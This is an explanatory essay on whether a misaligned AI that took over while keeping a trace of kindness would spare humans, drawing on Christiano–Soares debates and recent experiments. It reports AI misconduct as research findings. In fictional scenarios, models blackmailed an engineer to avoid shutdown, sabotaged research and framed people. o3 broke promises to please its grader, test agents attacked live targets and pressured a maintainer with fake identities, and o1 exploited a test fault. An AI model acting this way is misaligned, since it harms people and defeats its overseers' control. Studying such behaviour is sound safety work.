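# Would a slightly kind misaligned AI keep humans and animals alive, and would their lives be good?

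## What a slightly kind AI is, and why its treatment of people matters

A slightly kind misaligned AI is a hypothetical AI that has taken power against its makers' wishes and mostly pursues aims unrelated to people, but still spends a tiny part of its resources on what people want. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely such a system is and how people would fare under it. In one scenario, an AI controls Earth, will eventually control every galaxy within reach, and cares about people a billionth as much as it cares about everything else combined. The question is whether people would survive and, if so, where they would live, on whose terms, and whether their lives would be good.

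Some people who ask this question think the answer could matter soon. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. Christiano put the risk of AIs taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers skip precautions that would slow them down.

### Takeover without extinction

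An AI is misaligned when its aims go seriously against what its developers intended. Takeover means misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over Earth's future, other than through deals with humans that the AIs keep. Both definitions follow Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if a group of humans controls the AIs, or if minds copied from human brains hold a real share of the power.

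Christiano gave a plainer version in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, which Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*. In his scenario, AIs control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

That description can fit even if nobody dies. Extinction is separate, and Greenblatt defines it strictly, as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years because of the takeover. Under this definition, uploaded people, whose minds have been copied from their brains and run on computers, count as alive if they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. People also count as dead if the AI rewires their brains without consent until they want wildly different things. A reader could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere,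 which could change who counts as dead in several futures under a slightly kind AI.

Greenblatt's rough guess is that a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that human extinction is the expected outcome of using anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at everything. The loss of power is much less disputed. Christiano said in Toronto that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people lived through it. Survivors would have only what the AI chose to leave them, and they could not stop it from changing its mind.

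### Why indifference would be fatal

Slight kindness comes up in this debate as a possible exception to an older argument. That argument concerns an indifferent maximizer: an AI that pursues some goal unrelated to people and gives their survival no weight. One might expect such an AI to ignore people and go off to mine asteroids. Nate Soares of MIRI explains why it wouldn't, in a post from 2023 called *But why would the AI kill us?*

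Soares recalls (from old memory, as the post admits) that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area. Extra energy early on lets the AI think and build faster and launch its probes sooner. That matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, about three for every year of delay according to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The AI can take the forests' energy as well as the Sun's, which is vastly greater, so harvesting the forests only has to yield more energy than it uses.

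The AI would also want the Sun's energy. To capture all of it, the AI would surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would freeze in the dark. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that automated machinery, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could dismantle Mercury for building material in about 31 years. On that schedule, Earth would go dark within a human lifetime.

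Soares adds a strategic reason for an AI to kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them looks like less trouble than watching them forever.

A misaligned AI could also have a use for the materials in people's bodies. Soares answers the objection that humans haven't disassembled all the cows by saying that humans don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to them than a cow. A sufficiently capable AI would have no such difficulty with people. When cars replaced horses, the horse population collapsed, and the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. An AI's slight kindness toward people would be more or less the same kind of preference.

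In a comment on the post, Christiano thought Soares had overlooked the most important physical cause of death, which is very fast industrial growth. Building so many factories and power plants so quickly would wreck Earth's climate as a by-product. Redwood Research's notes also put this mechanism first, and give boiling oceans as one possible result.

These arguments hold up well for an AI with exactly zero concern for people, but look much weaker if it has any concern at all. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would raise the AI's total resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. If so, even a faint preference about people, whether for or against them, would outweigh everything on Soares's list. Another commenter made the same point about rivalry, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take little more of the AI's resources than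 the humans themselves, and far less than a trillionth of the total. Soares replied that his post was only about utter indifference. However, the post ends with the view that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### Kindness as a share of resources

The two sides mostly measure an AI's kindness by the share of its resources it would devote to what existing weaker beings want. A slightly kind AI is willing to devote a tiny share, such as a billionth or a trillionth. An AI that replaced humanity with cheerful creatures of its own design would not qualify, because those creatures didn't exist beforehand and nobody had asked for them. An AI that felt some fondness for people but always found a better use for its resources would not qualify either.

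The shares are less stingy than they look, because the total is so large. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes launched from here at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies, and they put the Milky Way at about 250 billion stars. Treating every galaxy as roughly Milky Way-sized gives these amounts:

| Share spent on people | What it comes to |
|---|---|
| A millionth | About 4,100 galaxies |
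| A billionth | About 4 galaxies |
| A trillionth | About 1 billion stars, or 1/240 of a galaxy |

Even the bottom row gives one star for every eight people now alive. The galaxy count is uncertain. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which would multiply each row by about five. His figure is higher because he sets the limit at light speed and seems to count more galaxies in the same volume. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which expects humanity to survive on a small share of this kind, uses the 4 billion figure. The factor of five hardly matters here, since nobody can guess an AI's kindness to within a factor of a thousand.

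Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend much more than that on preserving the environment, and they would also spend more on treating fictional characters well or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's motives were anything like as varied, it would be modest to expect a trillionth of its resources to go to its makers. Such small shares may come up so often because of how little is needed, as in Redwood Research's notes, where Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth.

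A share of the universe that could support everyone alive is still a dreadful result compared with what humanity could have had. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the ruin of all but a billionth of the universe a tragedy on a cosmic scale, with humanity shut in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. Whether one agrees depends on how much one cares about people who might have lived compared with people who are already alive.

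A slightly kind AI and an indifferent maximizer both take nearly everything and leave humanity powerless. But the slightly kind AI spares people if that requires only a small enough sacrifice of its other goals, while the indifferent maximizer won't sacrifice anything for them. They also differ in what can go wrong afterwards. The maximizer's victims are dead, since it has no reason to keep anyone alive. An AI with some interest in people may keep billions of them alive for a very long time, and how their lives go then depends greatly on what exactly it is interested in.

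### Where the concern might come from

Ordinary training might leave an AI with a billionth of kindness, even though nobody expects developers to aim for that. Large language models, the AI behind today's chatbots and agents, first learn to predict enormous quantities of human writing. People in that writing often show concern for one another and for weaker creatures, or argue about how much concern they owe. Developers then train the models further, rewarding answers that seem helpful and considerate. An AI can give such answers without caring at all. A takeover would be strong evidence that the training had largely failed, but the AI could still have picked up a little kindness from it.

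*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares slight kindness to how people would regard a newly discovered civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't set out to create such a civilization, and few would make large sacrifices for it. But most wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if saving it took very little effort and carried no risk. According to the essay, training on human data, or half-successful attempts at alignment, might plausibly leave AIs with about that much regard for humans.

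The If Anyone Builds It supplement similarly grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI might come to want people to be free and have their wishes met, because it has read about the idea in its training data. This would be only one of a vast number of preferences. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that AIs absorb preferences so easily, and they expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one if it does take hold. The two camps first disagree about whether any trace of such a preference would survive.

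### What would make the lives good

Whether humans and animals survive is only half of the opening question. The other half is whether their lives would be good. Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well into three families, which disagree more sharply about the futures considered here than about ordinary lives. For example, they can disagree about how well life goes for a woman who spends her days in a pleasant simulated town, convinced that it is the old Earth.

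On the first account, a life is good to the extent that it feels good. If her days are enjoyable, she is doing well, and the deception matters only if she finds out and minds.

On the second account, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. She wants to live on the real Earth among her real neighbours but doesn't live there, so her life is going worse than she believes. An AI that can edit desires is a problem for this account, because the AI could satisfy everyone by making them want whatever they already have. Defenders usually respond by counting only the desires a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly.

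The third account lists goods that make a life better whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Common examples are freedom, knowledge, friendship and achievement. The woman has lost at least two of these, however content she is. On this view, any life after a takeover probably lacks something important because people no longer govern themselves, but it could still be well worth living.

People also disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering across many lives. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or new lives. Some proponents give suffering more weight than most people do, while others think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst agonies. Humanity surviving a takeover is not necessarily good news on these views, especially for the second group. A dead planet would contain no suffering, while a reserve holding ten billion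 people for a million years would contain some even if the AI ran it kindly, and could contain a great deal if the AI's idea of kindness were slightly off.

The extreme case is called an s-risk, short for suffering risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any in Earth's history. The term comes up in discussions of AI because an AI with galaxies of computers could run more minds than have ever lived. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor have written a paper on how superintelligence might cause or prevent such outcomes. Greenblatt thinks that AIs that picked up odd preferences about humans in training could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though probably far less bad than a universe optimized for suffering.

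A slightly kind AI might treat people and animals in roughly five ways. It could limit its industry and keep sunlight reaching Earth so that life there continues. It could confine people to a reserve, a limited area or resource budget within which they live on without power over the wider future. It could scan people's brains and store the scans or run them as uploads, perhaps for trade with other civilizations. It could alter people to suit its own preferences, or help them in ways they would reject. Or it could keep animals and wild nature alive, with or without humans, possibly because it values a nematode nearly as much as a person.

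## Would a misaligned AI keep any kindness from its human training?

Soares and Christiano debated this at length in 2023, in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that broad concern for other kinds of beings is one human value among others, and that an AI won't arrive at it just by being smart. Christiano mostly agreed, but he thought the post also implied that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms, and he objected to that.

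### Christiano's argument from the human case

Christiano argued from the example of how people treat cows. People have tastes about cows that a specially designed cow-shaped object might satisfy better than a real cow, but they also care a little whether real cows get what cows want. They still kill cows for some benefit, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one. He thought it safe to say that humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist.

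Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, so they are the only evidence, and their kindness is above a millionth. As Christiano read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. That is a million times less than in humans, and he wanted to know what makes humans so unusual.

He also thought that messy preferences make a little kindness more likely. Human wants don't all come from one master goal, and they vary between people and within each person. If an AI's wants are similarly messy, there are many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Suppose, to simplify artificially, that a mind has a trillion separate preferences and each has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²), or about 63%. But if those trillion preferences all grow from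 a hundred roots, and each root has the same one-in-a-trillion chance, the total drops to about one in ten billion. Christiano himself noted that there are more chances for kindness when preferences are less correlated, but nobody knows how correlated an AI's preferences would be.

The last part of the argument is that selection is too weak to remove a trace of kindness. Evolution and AI training both tend to remove traits that drain a mind's resources, but neither has a noticeable tendency to remove a trait that uses only a trillionth of them. Whether a mind ends up with a trace of kindness therefore depends on accidents of how that kind of mind forms, which nobody understands well. Christiano concluded that nobody is in a position to put the probability of such kindness near zero. The same reasoning also limits optimism, because such weak selection would not preserve a trace of kindness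 either.

### Objections to learning from one case

Soares disputed the observation itself. He said he might pay $5 for all the fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. In his view, humans who help weaker creatures nearly always want to steer them as well, so humans aren't an example of the kindness Christiano had defined. Christiano answered that most people would ask the creatures, find out that they disliked the plan, and try something else. (Whether people would like the help an AI gave them is a separate problem, which comes up below with altered people.)

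Some critics compare the argument to a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Any species could look at its own quirks and decide that they must be common among minds. Christiano agreed that this objection would defeat a similar argument about art, since people only ask whether AIs will like art because people like it. But he argued that any creature that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the creature is not kind itself. This reply answers the charge of bias, but humans are still the only example. Soares thought the reply might work for an AI that grants wishes within a budget. He was much more doubtful that it works for an AI that does right by people in some intuitively reasonable way, because that seemed to him to be the human version of kindness again.

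Another objection is that human kindness was an evolutionary accident. Caring for one's own babies helped to pass on genes, and the instinct spilled over onto puppies and strangers. Christiano replied that AI training could have similar spillovers. Developers select models for doing things people like and for appearing kind, which seems at least as likely to produce kindness as anything that happened to early humans. A variant of the objection is that the instinct spilled over because the genome is small and can only specify a brain crudely. Christiano pointed out that people can easily tell kin from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and they still care a little about all of them.

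Others argue that kindness must be rare because the range of possible goals is vast. If a mind's goals are drawn at random, kindness should get no more weight than a wish for some particular squiggle, which is far less than a trillionth. But the same argument would imply that humans have no kindness. Christiano thought a guess about the space of all possible minds was weaker evidence than a single real mind. He answered the objection that nobody knows how to align an AI with anything by noting that nobody was trying to make humans kind either.

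### Yudkowsky's list of human accidents

Yudkowsky's case is more specific. He lists features of human history that pushed people towards kindness, and argues that an AI would share few of them. Christiano summarized the list like this:

- Early humans needed to trade favours, and weren't smart enough to keep explicit accounts of favours and kinship.
- They mostly lived among allies, so being nice to whoever was nearby paid off.
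- They used empathy to predict one another.
- For reasons that could have gone differently, they came to believe in religions and in objective morality.
- Evolution did not go on optimizing them for long once they could reason their way around their kinder instincts.

Yudkowsky has guessed that evolved aliens would have about a 5% chance of being nice. Christiano understood Yudkowsky's figure for AIs to be roughly zero.

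Soares made a similar case in an earlier post, *niceness is unnatural*. Compassion helped our ancestors, but other mechanisms could have helped them in the same way without any compassion. The form it took in humans depended on the details of their environment and on their brains, which run on few calories and use slow neurons working in parallel. Empathy is the most important example. People predict a friend's grief partly by feeling some of it, but an AI works differently and might predict the grief more accurately without feeling anything.

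Christiano found the list unpersuasive, partly for statistical reasons. If a single accident had made humans kind, humans might well be unusual. But if ten factors each contributed a little, other minds will have ten factors of their own, and the totals will tend to average out. He allowed that the ten might be cherry-picked for humans. A list of reasons for AIs to be kind is also easy to write. They train in settings where being kind to humans is a very good strategy, they closely imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and everyone around them expects them to seem kind.

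Yudkowsky expects such pressures to affect an AI much as evolution affected humans, who came to like sugar and sex because these once led to survival and children, but who now eat ice cream and use condoms. An AI that developers reward for seeming kind could likewise end up wanting some odd substitute for kindness. Christiano replied that the pressures on early humans were weaker, yet still produced kindness that lasted in new circumstances. He thought such arguments could lower the probability to 50% or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

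The point about empathy seems the strongest part of the case against AI kindness, because it concerns a mind's internal workings and good behaviour can't refute it. The averaging argument works well against confidence about aliens but less well when applied to AIs, because they might lack some factor that human kindness requires.

### Whether kindness would survive further training

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while humans were fairly dumb. Had it kept optimizing them as humans became smart, people would have got better at noticing when kindness put them at a disadvantage, and would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as they get smarter. Christiano thought this only matters if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness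 is a serious liability will stop being kind. After reading Christiano, one participant in the thread came to think kind aliens were more likely, but still considered kind AIs unlikely because of this argument. Another gave about a 90% chance that the first very powerful AIs would have no kindness at all.

The concession applies more clearly to ordinary kindness than to a trillionth as much. An AI with only a trillionth would already act ruthlessly in every training case where kindness required a noticeable sacrifice, so training would have almost nothing to correct. That trace of kindness could remain, or it could vanish by chance as training changed the rest of the AI's mind.

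Competition could also eliminate kindness after a takeover, if AIs build successors and the greediest ones spread fastest. A reply in a later discussion was that an AI that wants to keep power, for whatever reason, will do what that requires, so it can stay slightly kind to humans without falling behind. That seems right as long as the AIs can coordinate. In an all-out race, saving people could require a far larger sacrifice than a slightly kind AI is willing to make.

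Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that kindness would survive an AI's own reflection. He imagined someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people stopped because they came to think that "gods" was a confused idea, not because they became harsh towards gods. A superintelligence might find "weak", "existing" and "preferences" just as confused. Habryka expected that, after enough thought, he would give no special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano didn't believe that humans would drop 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had time to reflect, and Greenblatt thought it implausible that people would, on reflection, choose human extinction. The comparison with gods is also imperfect, because people stopped providing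 for the gods when they concluded that the gods didn't exist, and an AI would not discover that about people.

During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that people would survive, but hardly at all towards thinking that they would like the result. At the start he guessed that people would mostly end up dead, because there are so many different ways of "caring" about weaker beings, and he wasn't sure whether to go above 90% on that. He granted that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in precisely the right way would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. Later he wrote that the conversation was moving him towards the view that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it prefers. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a probability of at least one in a thousand for this,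 and left open what his final view would be.

In the same comments, Christiano still put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, and he called a takeover serious, irreversible and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. He mainly wanted people to stop arguing as if death were certain, because he thought it made them look unreasonable without strengthening their case. By 2026 he thought there was a real chance of a takeover within a year.

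### Evidence from current models

The 2023 argument relied almost entirely on analogies with humans. There is now some direct evidence from language models, and at first sight it favours Christiano. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and that of a median human. (Extrapolated volition is what someone would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be.) His work with the models informs this judgement, but he can only judge them by what they do, and a model that cares about people will behave the same way most of the time as one that has learned what its graders like.

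Some experiments try to get past this by checking whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4 and other companies' models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it still did such things:

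| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| More of the same, about 85 million tokens (word fragments) | About 1% |

The researchers then tried a dataset in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only advises. Three million tokens of this did as well as the 85 million. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the result was much worse, with a rate of 19%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

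These results suggest that models can learn more than a list of forbidden acts from text about good conduct, which gives some support to the idea that an AI might pick up concern for people from what it reads. But some of the improvement may apply only to a character the model plays, since a model can learn a great deal about a kind character without having that character's concerns. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. And after the training on the constitution, models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

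What carries over from training also depends on what a model has read earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models identical training in good behaviour and found that they could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had read beforehand. Earlier reading can therefore shape whether an AI learns kindness from its training, but AIs trained to behave equally kindly can still end up with different values. Sometimes good behaviour hardly carries over. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on temptations like those in their test, it misbehaved less on the test but no less on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

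Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains from the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a grader scores the results. But their tasks reward harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't test the argument Christiano found compelling, which is about training where kindness makes it harder to score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards, which is usually impossible to tell because the two match.

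So the researchers made the preferences of the automated grader and OpenAI's leadership conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They didn't state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might suspect a test and act accordingly. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

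| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. The same trend appeared on average in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where nothing moral is at stake. Over the run, the model sided more and more with the grader against users and leadership, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

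This is one way an AI could behave kindly throughout its training without having any kindness. It would treat people well because a grader was watching, and after a takeover there may be no grader. However, the copies of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't describe the models people use. The test is also about honesty, which is related to kindness but different from it.

A more alarming example comes from an accident in 2026. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing AI agents on cyber security challenges with their safety filters off, some agents tried to attack targets on the live internet. According to the institute's statement, reproduced in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Dunton (2026) reported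 in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed, and the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes reported no known real-world harm.

The agents might have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how they would treat someone they knew to be real. If not, they were willing to deceive and pressure a stranger for the sake of a test challenge.

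These experiments also can't detect slight kindness, because each one sets concern for people, or something near it, against a task or a reward and records which the model chooses. A model that gave concern for people a billionth of the weight would choose the task or reward every time, exactly like a model with no concern at all. But a superintelligence that had already taken over could spare people while giving up almost nothing else it wanted. Nobody has tested a model in anything like that situation, or one that could rethink and rewrite its own goals.

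### Whether a superintelligence would be ruthless

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from the good behaviour of today's models. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that, in practice, only two things can explain an AI's impressive abilities. The AI can imitate skilled humans, or it can search for actions that bring about the future it wants, an approach he calls consequentialism. He believes that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the humans they imitate mostly aren't.

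Byrnes doesn't think imitation can produce a superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, in the hope that they develop new sciences. Humanity did something like this, starting with no textbooks. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. He argues that only a test of what works could keep them on track, and that over the centuries, what they had learned from humans would be diluted until everything came from that test. He expects a new kind of AI to reach superintelligence first, but his conclusion is the same if language models get there.

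Byrnes expects this kind of search to corrupt even harmless-sounding aims. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans are consequentialists too, but they evolved social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes hopes programmers will give AIs similar instincts, but he says nobody yet knows how.

One commenter replied that an AI might imitate the whole process by which people invent things, including their social instincts. It could then pursue goals over long periods without being ruthless, as most humans do. Byrnes answered that models are much better at imitating a person who has already learned something than at imitating the process of learning it. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, which weakens Byrnes's claim that language models'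 abilities come almost entirely from imitation. That criticism seems fair, but it hardly helps the optimists' case, given reinforcement learning's effect on o3.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he responds to Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that training gives AIs a tangle of alien drives. He points out that humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have made them want it directly. Language models, by contrast, learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, which makes these ideas more likely to shape their motivations. This is a good reply to the comparison with ice cream and condoms, although, as Carlsmith says, understanding a concept doesn't guarantee being motivated by it.

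Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its absence as evidence that alignment is easier. He had not yet seen a really worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal. When models misbehaved, it was mostly for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task or staying in operation. He still finds some of their private reasoning creepy, and he thinks it quite plausible that their motives are strange underneath and will stay that way.

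Carlsmith's main answer to Soares and Yudkowsky is that an AI with strange motives can be safe without wanting the same future as humans, provided that it reliably refuses to do certain things, such as seizing power. An honest person refuses to lie even when lying would prevent five other lies, and Carlsmith hopes for AIs that treat rogue behaviour in the same way. Their idea of what counts as rogue wouldn't have to match ours perfectly. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

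But this answer is about preventing a takeover. If a takeover has happened, the refusals have failed, and what happens to people depends on what the AI wants for the future. In that case, Carlsmith mostly accepts the pessimists' premise that pushing slightly wrong long-term values to the extreme produces a world roughly worthless to humans. He makes an exception for values that put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right".

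Slight kindness would have to fall under that exception. A billionth could count as non-trivial, since it is about four galaxies. Byrnes's argument is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a ruthless AI can pursue several aims at once and one of them could concern people. His example of the drugged human is more troubling, because an AI that kept a trace of concern for people and pursued it as ruthlessly as its other aims would keep them alive but might do terrible things to make them happy.

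## Earth left in sunlight: what survival costs the AI and when slight concern is enough

If an AI takes over and still cares slightly about people, the simplest thing it could do for them is leave Earth alone, with enough sunlight for life to go on. Whether it would do so depends on how much it would have to give up and how strong that concern is compared with everything else it wants.

### The $77 argument

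An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a bit less than half a billionth, to leave a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky (2024) calculates this fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using Earth's radius of about 6,400 km and its distance of about 150 million km from the Sun. He was responding to some people who want AI development to speed up and who argue that superintelligence is safe because the Solar System has so much matter and energy that an AI would have no need for Earth.

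Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 just because he would hardly miss it. He might if he wanted to, but we can infer very little about what he wants from the size of his fortune.

People probably couldn't get sunlight by trading for it, either. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But an AI would trade sunlight for people's work only if the work was worth more to it than whatever it could do with the sunlight itself, which would be surprising. Yudkowsky compares the hope for such a trade to a plan to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault may like Oreos, but he can get one for less. Ricardo's result also assumes that both sides continue to exist. Despite the possible gains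 from trade, Europeans took land in the Americas, because the land could be worth more to them than anything its inhabitants would produce in trade.

One commenter objected that conquest also takes resources. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would spend more than it gained. This is a good objection while people can still resist. It is much weaker after a takeover, when they can't, and an AI could take Earth's sunlight without fighting anyone on Earth.

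The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight rather than just a few gigawatts' worth. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training on harder and harder problems makes an AI more tenacious. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start the program, and made the program print the answer. Even a relaxed AI might build a successor that isn't relaxed. And if an AI has a hundred different wants, more energy only has to keep helping a little with one of them for the AI to want all the sunlight.

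Commenters pointed out that some very strong game-playing programs don't try to win by as much as they can. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, often gives up points near the end of a game it is winning and finishes half a point ahead, because DeepMind trained it to win by any margin. An AI with goals it could fully satisfy might likewise leave sunlight unused. But AlphaGo doesn't give up those points to help its opponent. An AI like that could shade Earth just as carelessly, and another AI whose goals required more energy could take whatever sunlight the first one left.

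Others replied that Arnault does give money away. He has given about $100 million to charity, which is roughly 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times $77, so it would have been correct to guess that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. Critics answered that he gives to causes he chooses, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that an AI would have plenty of other candidates for its charity, including all the AI models that came before it. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault gave $77 each to random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

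But Earth differs from a random item because people already live here, they are asking only to keep what they have, and no other species built the AI. One commenter guessed that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. That seems likely, though it is a guess about a human rather than an AI.

Yudkowsky later clarified that he was attacking only the argument from size. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care in this way, but he argues for that elsewhere. The essay therefore leaves open whether a slightly kind AI would spare Earth, although its title suggests otherwise.

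### When the choice would fall due

An AI might not have to decide whether to leave Earth in sunlight for decades. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, worked out how Earth's light would fade if an AI followed Armstrong and Sandberg's plan and turned Mercury into solar collectors over 31 years. Each batch of collectors powers the building of the next, so most of them go up near the end. Earth would get almost its usual light for 27 years, lose a few percent in the 28th, and lose nearly all the rest in the last two or three years. The surface would then freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries. An AI could probably go faster, since thinner collectors would need less than a hundredth of the material.

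The AI could prevent this by keeping the line between the Sun and Earth clear. If it left a permanently empty band in the swarm along the plane of Earth's orbit, it would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, or 1 part in 25,000. If the collectors could steer out of the way as Earth passed, the loss would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to Yudkowsky's figure, but the AI would have to fit them with engines.

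These figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 100 times as wide as Earth. For the whole Sun to shine on Earth, a swarm near Mercury's orbit would need a hole with about 30,000 times the area, or an empty band covering about 0.7% of the swarm's area. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that went through the hole and missed Earth. Even without them, the AI would lose a small part of one star's output, and it might eventually have 10²¹ stars.

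However, the AI would have to maintain the gap in the swarm. Collectors fail and drift, and if the AI stopped replacing or steering them, they would gradually shade Earth. So its concern for people would have to last as long as they needed the sunlight.

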